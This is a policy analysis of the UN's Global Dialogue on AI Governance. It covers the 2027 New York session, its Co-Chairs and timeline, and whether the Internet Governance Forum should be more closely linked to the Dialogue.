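No UN announcement has named DESA to the Dialogue's secretariat for 2027. DESA was not among the four bodies that supported the Geneva session, and Global Partners Digital describes those four as the Dialogue's secretariat in general. The UN's page for the 2027 Dialogue lists the dates and Co-Chairs but no secretariat.

Whether DESA will join the Dialogue's secretariat is still open, because the resolution leaves secretariat support to the Secretary-General. The Geneva arrangement would favour adding it, since the ITU belonged to the secretariat and ran the neighbouring summit there, and DESA will help run the neighbouring Forum in New York. In any case, DESA staff will have to coordinate rooms, registration and timing with whoever organises the Dialogue, but this would not give DESA a say in the agenda or the consultations.

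### The Co-Chairs and their extra task

On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue. They are Mutryce Agatha Williams, the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Jihoon Cha, the ambassador of the Republic of Korea.

Williams recently helped lead talks among governments when she co-facilitated the Assembly's "revitalization" process, which deals with how the Assembly itself works, during its 2025–26 session, according to *H.E. Dr. Mutryce A. Williams Recognized for Leadership in Advancing the Revitalization* (2026), from her government's information service, SKNIS. Cha had already taken an interest in the Panel and the Dialogue. In February 2026 he and Kenya's ambassador hosted a meeting on AI diplomacy. *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026) reports that participants widely agreed that the UN had a unique responsibility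 to provide an inclusive forum and a shared evidence base. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026) reports that Cha's government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers. This may help him with governments that worry about the UN slowing AI down, though it also gives his country a stake in the result.

López and Tammsaar only had to identify the main topics and draft a summary, according to the United Nations' *Co-facilitators and Co-chairs for the intergovernmental processes*. Williams and Cha must also lead the consultations on common understandings, a task the resolution gives only to the Co-Chairs of their Dialogue.

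This extra task is the hardest of the three because it depends on governments' agreement. Such UN consultations normally aim for consensus, so any determined government can delay or weaken the result. The United States voted against the Panel's members in February and objected to the Russian draft in November, so the Co-Chairs cannot count on its cooperation. A short list of priorities therefore seems more likely than a detailed text.

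### The calendar

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2026 | Appointment of Williams and Cha |
| 3–4 May 2027 | Second Dialogue, with the Panel's next report |
| 5–6 May 2027 | Twelfth STI Forum |
| July 2027 | Political forum on the Sustainable Development Goals |
| September 2027 | Opening of the Assembly's eighty-second session and high-level review of the Compact |

The first Co-Chairs took up their post on 31 October 2025, 248 days before the Geneva session. Williams and Cha have a larger job and only 199 days until the New York session, seven weeks less than the first Co-Chairs had.

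The Center on International Cooperation gives September 2027 as the date of the review, about four months after the New York session. López and Tammsaar took nine weeks to publish their summary. At the same pace, the New York summary would appear in early July 2027, leaving governments about ten weeks to consider it before the new Assembly session opens. The Assembly could hold the review later in that session, which runs for a year, but the Co-Chairs cannot plan on the extra time.

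As a rough comparison, the negotiations on resolution 79/325 took a little over seven months from the first consultation to adoption, even though that text dealt mostly with procedure. Consultations that started in January 2027 and took as long would end in August, just in time for the review. The task is feasible, but only if governments have narrowed down the priorities before they arrive in New York. If the Co-Chairs waited for the Dialogue before starting on the substance, they would have to settle it over the summer.

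### Proposals for the second Dialogue

The most developed proposals come from the Center on International Cooperation at New York University. In January 2026, before the first session, Camelli and de Mooij proposed that the Dialogue work towards a Global AI Governance Roadmap. They divided it into pillars, each with outcomes and annexes that would contain the deliverables. The first pillar covers managing AI risks, and its first annex is a Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework, a common approach to testing the most advanced models. Splitting the roadmap into annexes would presumably let governments finish the parts they agree on without waiting for the rest.

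After Geneva, the Center on International Cooperation argued in an article of 30 September that the months between sessions would determine whether wide participation turned into political agreement. It recommended using the first Co-Chairs' summary as a guide to where governments already agree and where gaps remain, and singled out the protection of children as a recurring theme. In November, the Center wrote that the Co-Chairs could use the Scientific Panel's work as a "scientific compass" for the consultations and for the structure of the session. It also expects the Co-Chairs' choices about themes and consultations to set a precedent for the Dialogue beyond its present mandate.

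Relying on the Panel is sensible because its members do not speak for governments, but the Panel will not present its next annual report until the Dialogue in May. Consultations before then will have to draw mainly on the preliminary report of July 2026 and the thematic briefs the Panel has begun to publish. A brief published in February would probably influence the common understandings more than a full report in May.

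Child protection has a better chance in 2027 than the Center's idea of an evaluation framework. It appears in the first Co-Chairs' areas of convergence, and governments that disagree on most other issues can support it. An evaluation framework would be more useful for managing the risks of advanced systems, but there was no visible agreement on one in Geneva, and it would require technical work that diplomats cannot do in a few months. The common understandings could still list evaluation as a priority and leave the method to others.

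In a report published by the Global Network Initiative, civil society coalitions call for the second Dialogue to correct the first one's gaps in participation and to ground every discussion in international human rights standards. The Co-Chairs can do much to improve participation themselves, for example by inviting more women and Indigenous speakers and allowing more time for exchange. The demand on human rights is harder to meet in the common understandings, because several governments and groups did not mention human rights in their Geneva statements.

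Secretary-General António Guterres went further than any of these on 23 November 2026. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. The New York session and the planned date of the review both come before that deadline in November 2027. The consultations are the obvious place in the UN to begin, but their mandate covers only priority areas. Even a very successful round would settle only which risks governments want to tackle together, and they would still have to negotiate the framework and the oversight body. The Panel could not provide the oversight under its present terms, which limit it to synthesising and analysing research. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so it will be up to his successor to keep pressing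 governments.

### Whether the pairing helps

López's argument that the two meetings complement each other is fair, since both are about technology for development. The pairing could also widen the Dialogue's audience, because officials who work on health, farming or energy attend the Forum and might otherwise never discuss AI governance. This point and most of those below, for and against the pairing, are inferences.

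Holding both meetings in the same week should save money for delegates and NGOs that want to attend both, since they pay for one journey. This matters because the Dialogue has no budget of its own. The saving for the UN is less certain, as the two events have different organisers and each needs its own rooms, interpreters and staff.

The New York location probably helps attendance at the Dialogue more than the Forum does. Nearly every member state has a permanent mission there, so countries that sent nobody to Geneva could take part without paying for travel. The Forum's delegates would make up only a small share of the Dialogue's participants. The Dialogue may instead raise attendance at the Forum, if some of the ministers who come for the Dialogue stay on.

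For the same reason, crowding is a bigger danger for the Forum than for the Dialogue. In 2026 the Forum had 65 side events over three days, and the General Assembly and the Economic and Social Council held a joint meeting on technology and young entrepreneurs the day before it opened. In 2027 the Dialogue will occupy the two days before the Forum, including the day used for the joint meeting in 2026. Small missions will face four consecutive days of meetings, and journalists are more likely to cover the Dialogue's two days on AI than the Forum's two days on just transitions. The organisers could reduce the problem by moving some side events online, as more than half were in 2026.

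Access to the building is a problem for people from outside government. For the 2026 Forum, participants without a UN pass had to register in advance, and according to the United Nations page, the secretariat would not follow up on individual requests for visa letters or raise visa issues with the United States. Civil society groups had asked for help with visas after Geneva. If the Dialogue adopts the Forum's rules, participants from poorer countries will find it harder to attend in New York than in Switzerland, as the civil society letter of April 2025 warned.

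Placing the Dialogue next to a development meeting could also leave less room for AI safety. The Forum's 2026 summary gives some reason to worry, since it covers unequal access at length but includes almost nothing about dangerous capabilities or loss of control. But the Forum has no power over the Dialogue's agenda. Williams and Cha choose the main topics, and safe, secure and trustworthy AI comes first on the resolution's list. If safety gets little space in New York, the more likely reason is that most governments put capacity-building first, as they did in the consultations before Geneva, even though the neighbouring event there was a technology summit.

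## Whether the Internet Governance Forum should have a larger role

DESA houses the secretariat of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a UN forum where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups already discuss AI. The IGF is almost two decades older than the Dialogue, and some IGF participants wanted the UN to build the Dialogue on the forum. The General Assembly created a separate meeting instead, and has not settled how the two should work together.

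### How the IGF works

Governments agreed to create the IGF at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit on digital technology and development. In the Tunis Agenda of 18 November 2005, they asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a forum where everyone with a stake in the internet could discuss public policy. The forum first met in late 2006 and had held twenty annual meetings by 2025, according to the *PNAI Policy Brief 2025* (2025) from the IGF Policy Network on AI, one of its working groups. Governments offer to host the meeting, and its location changes. Only one has been held entirely online, because of the pandemic.

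The Secretary-General appoints a Multistakeholder Advisory Group of 40 people to plan the IGF's programme, and a public call invites session proposals. The resulting agenda is crowded. The IGF (2026) schedule for this year's meeting lists 359 sessions in 14 rooms, whereas the Co-Chairs of the Geneva Dialogue grouped its thematic discussions into four clusters.

The forum publishes summary reports and "messages" from each meeting, but participants do not negotiate a text. The reports and messages have an effect only if officials or companies act on them. Much of the work happens between meetings, in policy networks and in more than 30 "dynamic coalitions" on particular subjects. The IGF also has more than 170 national, regional and youth versions.

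### What the General Assembly decided in December 2025

The IGF's mandate was originally temporary. The UN General Assembly extended it for ten years in 2015 and reconsidered it in December 2025, when it reviewed the results of the World Summit. The Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*, of 17 December, made the IGF a permanent forum of the UN and kept its secretariat in DESA.

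They were less definite about money. They wanted the secretariat to have "appropriate staffing and resources", and invited the Secretary-General to propose, with DESA's support, a way to fund the forum sustainably. In April 2026 DESA convened experts from governments, business, civil society and the UN to discuss the permanent mandate. Their report, the IGF's *Internet Governance Forum Expert Group Meeting* (2026), states that the UN's regular budget will probably cover only part of the costs. Most of the money for staff, premises and activities would still have to come from outside that budget.

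The same resolution has four paragraphs on AI, and the Assembly did not mention the IGF in any of them. It welcomed the Dialogue, noted the work on setting up the Panel, and asked a UN working group on AI to map the UN's capacity-building programmes and report on them at the Geneva Dialogue. Member states were evidently willing to give another body a formal part in the Dialogue, so they probably left the IGF out deliberately.

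Other paragraphs allow the IGF to discuss AI. Member states called the IGF the primary multistakeholder platform for internet governance, "including emerging issues", and asked it to involve developing countries more in discussions of emerging technologies. They also asked it to report its results to relevant UN bodies, and named it as a source for the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. The common understandings from the Dialogue are an input to the same review, so governments should have material from both forums by then.

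### The Policy Network on AI

Participants at the IGF's 2022 meeting in Addis Ababa suggested a policy network on AI, and the forum launched one the following year. Anyone can join its monthly online meetings. The network publishes recommendations but has no budget to carry them out, and it had to seek a new mandate in each of its first three years. Its 2023 report covered the interoperability of AI governance, the environment, and gender and race. In 2024 the network covered interoperability and the environment again, and added labour issues and liability for harm.

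In 2025 the IGF Policy Network on AI turned to the IGF's own role in AI governance. It held an online consultation on 3 June, and its *IGF in the Global AI Dialogue* (2025) lists 87 participants. Some participants wanted the network to gather the AI messages from all IGF sessions into one paper and take it to the bodies writing AI frameworks. Others asked for a regular channel for African and other regional views, or for training for people affected by AI systems. One suggestion was to use the IGF to test whether international AI instruments are practical and compatible with one another.

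The discussion continued on 25 June at the IGF's annual meeting in Lillestrøm, Norway. *IGF 2025 Global AI Governance* (Nisar, Zunair and colleagues, 2025) reports wide support for the IGF as a platform for coordination and a clear call to avoid duplicated policies. Researchers in the audience said they struggled to navigate overlapping frameworks and standards. Paloma Lara-Castro of Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, said that centralised UN discussions create barriers for civil society, according to Digital Watch's *Global AI Governance* (2025). The official reports of the two events contain many ideas for the IGF but no proposal that it host the Dialogue.

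In its November 2025 policy brief, the network asked for a permanent, year-round AI track within the IGF, with consistent resources. It also proposed that the IGF seek formal liaison or observer roles at bodies such as the G7, the G20 and the OECD. These requests came largely from people already active in the IGF, so they are weak evidence of demand from governments or AI companies.

CADE's *IGF MAG approves four Policy Networks for 2026* reports that the advisory group chose AI as one of four subjects for this year's policy networks, after reviewing more than 60 proposals. The network has therefore got part of what it wanted, since its work continues but has not been made permanent.

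### Three positions on the IGF and the Dialogue

Early drafts of resolution 79/325 pointed away from the IGF, and the final text does not name it. In March 2025 Hosein Badran (2025), from the internet's technical community, commented on the zero draft on a mailing list of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. He wrote that governments seemed to be heading for a new forum that would not coincide with the IGF. He added that it would need new funding and that nobody had explained where this would come from. In the end, the Assembly gave the Dialogue no budget of its own.

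No organisation seems to have made a full case for the IGF to host the Dialogue. The Policy Network on AI came closest in early 2025, in a submission to the negotiations. It wanted the UN to integrate the Dialogue into existing mechanisms, "particularly the Internet Governance Forum", and suggested a yearly session aligned with the IGF. But it also listed the AI for Good summit and UNESCO's forum on AI ethics as platforms to draw on, so it was not asking for the IGF to run the event alone. By November it described a smaller role for the IGF, as a complement to dialogues that intergovernmental bodies lead.

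A formal link between the two has more support. In May 2026 EuroDIG, the European regional version of the IGF, proposed that the IGF's advisory group and the Scientific Panel exchange non-voting liaisons. DENIC, the registry for German domain names, suggests in *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026) that this might help because the Panel has no internet experts apart from Maria Ressa, a former co-chair of the IGF's Leadership Panel, and the advisory group is similarly short of AI experts. The advisory group has put off discussing the proposal.

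A link also has some official backing. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment in April 2026* (2026) describes a UN text under which the IGF is to cooperate closely with the Dialogue and avoid duplication. The text probably comes from the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which follows up on the World Summit and met that month. The civil society letter of April 2025 also called for a link, but in the opposite direction, with the Dialogue feeding into the IGF.

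No one clearly advocates keeping the two forums separate, although that is close to the present arrangement. The closest argument for it is a view that DENIC attributes to people in business, technology companies and computer science, who see AI governance as a new problem that needs new principles. The internet depends on shared resources that need worldwide coordination, such as domain names, while data and algorithms are not suited to such coordination. People from the internet community reply that principles such as openness, accountability and multistakeholder participation also apply to AI. This disagreement is more about principles than institutions, and someone who wants new rules for AI could still accept the two forums exchanging reports.

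### Requests for coordination in 2026

The organisers of the first Dialogue asked contributors which existing initiatives it should build on, a question that Aneja and Gupta praised. The Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre at National Law University Delhi, repeatedly named the IGF. In February 2026, the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections and Recommendations* called for mechanisms to coordinate the Dialogue and the Panel with the IGF and other processes, with the September 2027 review in mind.

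Hickock (2026), in *Oral Input into the Informal Stakeholder Consultation*, repeated the request on 18 March on behalf of both organisations, citing the "deep linkage between AI and data governance". Hickock also proposed thematic working groups that would stay active between the Geneva and New York sessions. In a written submission, the Centre for Communication Governance suggested holding regional consultations for the Dialogue through the IGF and its national and regional networks, and setting up a multistakeholder advisory group like the IGF's.

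Just before the Geneva session, Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar argued in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that the Dialogue's success would depend largely on learning from the World Summit process. All four contributions come from the same two organisations, so they do not show how widely others share the view.

This question fell within the scope of "Dialogue of Dialogues", the last segment of the Geneva programme on 7 July. It was a ninety-minute session on how the various AI initiatives complement each other, according to the timetable on eTrade for all. One keynote speaker was Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of civil society organisations in more than 60 countries.

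Chima (2026), in *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*, said he felt "a bit uneasy" about a conversation that looked only to the future, because AI governance does not start from a blank slate. He said people were still trying to get digital governance right while under pressure to "leapfrog" to AI. He cited the World Summit process, the IGF and the Commission on Science and Technology for Development as proof that sustained engagement across forums is worthwhile. His examples give good reason to learn from the IGF, whichever body runs the Dialogue.

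Jennifer Chung, who chairs the IGF's advisory group, also spoke in Geneva that month, at a separate annual meeting on the World Summit's goals. She discussed the need for the main digital forums to coordinate, according to WACC's *3 conferences, 3 contrasts*.

### Arguments for a larger role

The IGF already attracts a large and varied crowd. CADE's *Internet Governance Forum 2026 (IGF 2026)* gives an expected attendance of more than 9,000 people from over 165 countries. That is at least twice the Geneva Dialogue's attendance by any count. People can attend the IGF online or in person.

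But the Dialogue is better at engaging governments. Most member states sent a delegation to Geneva, and dozens of ministers came, while the experts whom DESA convened in April thought the IGF needed to engage governments more. The choice of host can also keep people away from the IGF. Komaitis (2024) wrote in *Digital Governance Needs the IGF More Than It Needs a New UN Office* that many civil society groups and human rights advocates had decided not to attend that year's meeting in Saudi Arabia, out of protest or fear for their safety. So the IGF could bring more people from outside government into the Dialogue, but there is little reason to expect ministers to attend if the Dialogue moved to the IGF.

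The IGF's national and regional networks are a better argument for a larger role. They exist in a majority of member states and could gather views from people who will never travel to New York. This would help with a weakness of the Dialogue, which admits only people backed by an organisation. However, the networks are uneven, the April experts wanted more predictable funding for them, and a national IGF does not speak for its country. The networks are well suited to consultations, and using them for that would not require the IGF to host anything.

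Duplication is also a burden on small delegations and NGOs, which have to find the time and money for both the Dialogue and the IGF. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) compares the Dialogue to the IGF as a body that can set the global agenda but cannot make binding decisions. Their subjects also overlap, since interoperability was on the agenda in Geneva and has appeared in two of the Policy Network's reports.

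But the overlap is only partial. The Dialogue receives the Panel's yearly report, and the New York session is tied to common understandings among governments, which have no equivalent at the IGF. A merged event would also depend on a secretariat that is already short of money. Sharing papers and holding joint consultations would avoid much of the duplication at lower cost.

### Arguments against a larger role

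The most serious objection to the IGF as host is that governments have to agree on the common understandings, and the IGF does not negotiate. Many of its supporters want to keep it that way. In December 2025, the Assembly asked the forum to work on a dialogue among governments. The April experts recommended adapting existing formats for this rather than creating a new government track. DENIC explains the concern that separate government meetings could eventually turn the IGF into an intergovernmental organisation with a mandate to negotiate.

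The IGF does not negotiate, which is a good reason not to ask it to produce the common understandings. It is a weaker reason not to hold the Dialogue alongside the IGF, because the Co-Chairs can consult governments before and after the session. The STI Forum does not negotiate either, and the Assembly still chose to hold the 2027 Dialogue alongside it.

Another objection is that many AI questions have little to do with the internet. Testing a powerful model for dangerous capabilities, for example, is a different problem from managing domain names. The IGF's supporters can answer that its mandate covers emerging issues and that the Policy Network has already worked on liability and labour.

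That answer is only partly convincing. The network's 2025 brief lists eleven possible topics for future work, including health, education, cybersecurity and quantum technology, but none is devoted to the safety of the most advanced models. The IGF could take up the subject, but it would need to attract more people who know it well. The network recommended targeted recruitment of AI experts and well-regarded researchers.

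The Dialogue's fixed alternation between Geneva and New York is a practical obstacle to the IGF hosting it. The IGF meets where a government offers to host it, and the April experts wanted to keep this rotation because it strengthens local networks and broadens participation. They also suggested using UN regional headquarters if no host comes forward, so the two meetings could conceivably end up in the same city one year. The Assembly could also change the Dialogue's venues when it reviews the Compact. Until then, the alternation rules out hosting in most years, but it does not stop the IGF from sending a paper or a delegation.

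Having the IGF host the Dialogue therefore looks unrealistic before the review and doubtful after it. A formal link between the two is much easier to defend, because it would give the Dialogue access to the IGF's networks without forcing the IGF to become a negotiating body.

### The complaint about the UN's digital office

Komaitis made a related complaint about the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which helps to run the Dialogue. In December 2024, when the UN was still setting up the office, he argued that it would take on work the IGF could do. Its planned functions included facilitating multistakeholder policy dialogue. He also pointed out that the internet community had rejected a similar idea, a UN "Digital Cooperation Forum", in 2023.

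His main figures, a projected $6–10 million for 2025 and 2026 and a staff of around 20, came from the Secretary-General's budget submission. He asked why the UN did not give this money to the IGF, which had broad support and needed it. He also thought that locating the Office in New York would concentrate digital policy in a place that does not welcome outsiders, and suggested that the IGF's community should act as a check on the Office's work.

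Komaitis's argument about the overlap is reasonable, but the argument about money is weaker. The Office was to absorb the staff and resources of the Secretary-General's technology envoy, so not all of the sum was new. Nothing suggests that governments would have given the rest to the IGF.

Competition for donors is a more plausible problem. The Office, the Dialogue and the IGF all need voluntary contributions, and a foundation or ministry with a limited budget for digital policy may well prefer to fund AI, the newer subject. This is an inference, and evidence that donors have moved their money would make it much stronger.

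The division of labour inside the UN may affect the attention the IGF receives more than its funding. The Office works on the Dialogue and DESA works on the IGF, so staff who prepare the Dialogue have no built-in reason to work with the IGF. In December 2025 the Assembly noted the Office's task of coordinating digital cooperation across the UN, but left the IGF with DESA. Bringing DESA into the Dialogue's secretariat for the New York session would be a simple way to connect the Dialogue with the IGF.

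### The 2026 IGF in Nairobi

The 2026 IGF meets in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December (APC, 2026), so it has not yet discussed the Dialogue. The IGF (2026) agenda for a planning meeting in June listed the Dialogue among the processes the programme should take into account. The IGF (2026) summary of that meeting records interest in aligning the forum with new AI governance initiatives while avoiding duplication.

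The choice of theme suggests some caution about moving too far into AI. Kenya, the host, proposed "Governing the Future of Intelligence". Participants wanted wording that kept the focus on internet governance, and the advisory group preferred "Governing the Internet in the Age of Intelligence", which became the main part of the official theme.

The IGF's Nairobi meeting is well timed for the New York session, which opens four and a half months later. Williams and Cha have to take stakeholders' contributions into account in their consultations, so the IGF could send them a short paper in January without any new mandate. The paper could set out where participants in Nairobi agreed and disagreed about AI. A few pages on two or three priorities would be more useful than the messages from every session.
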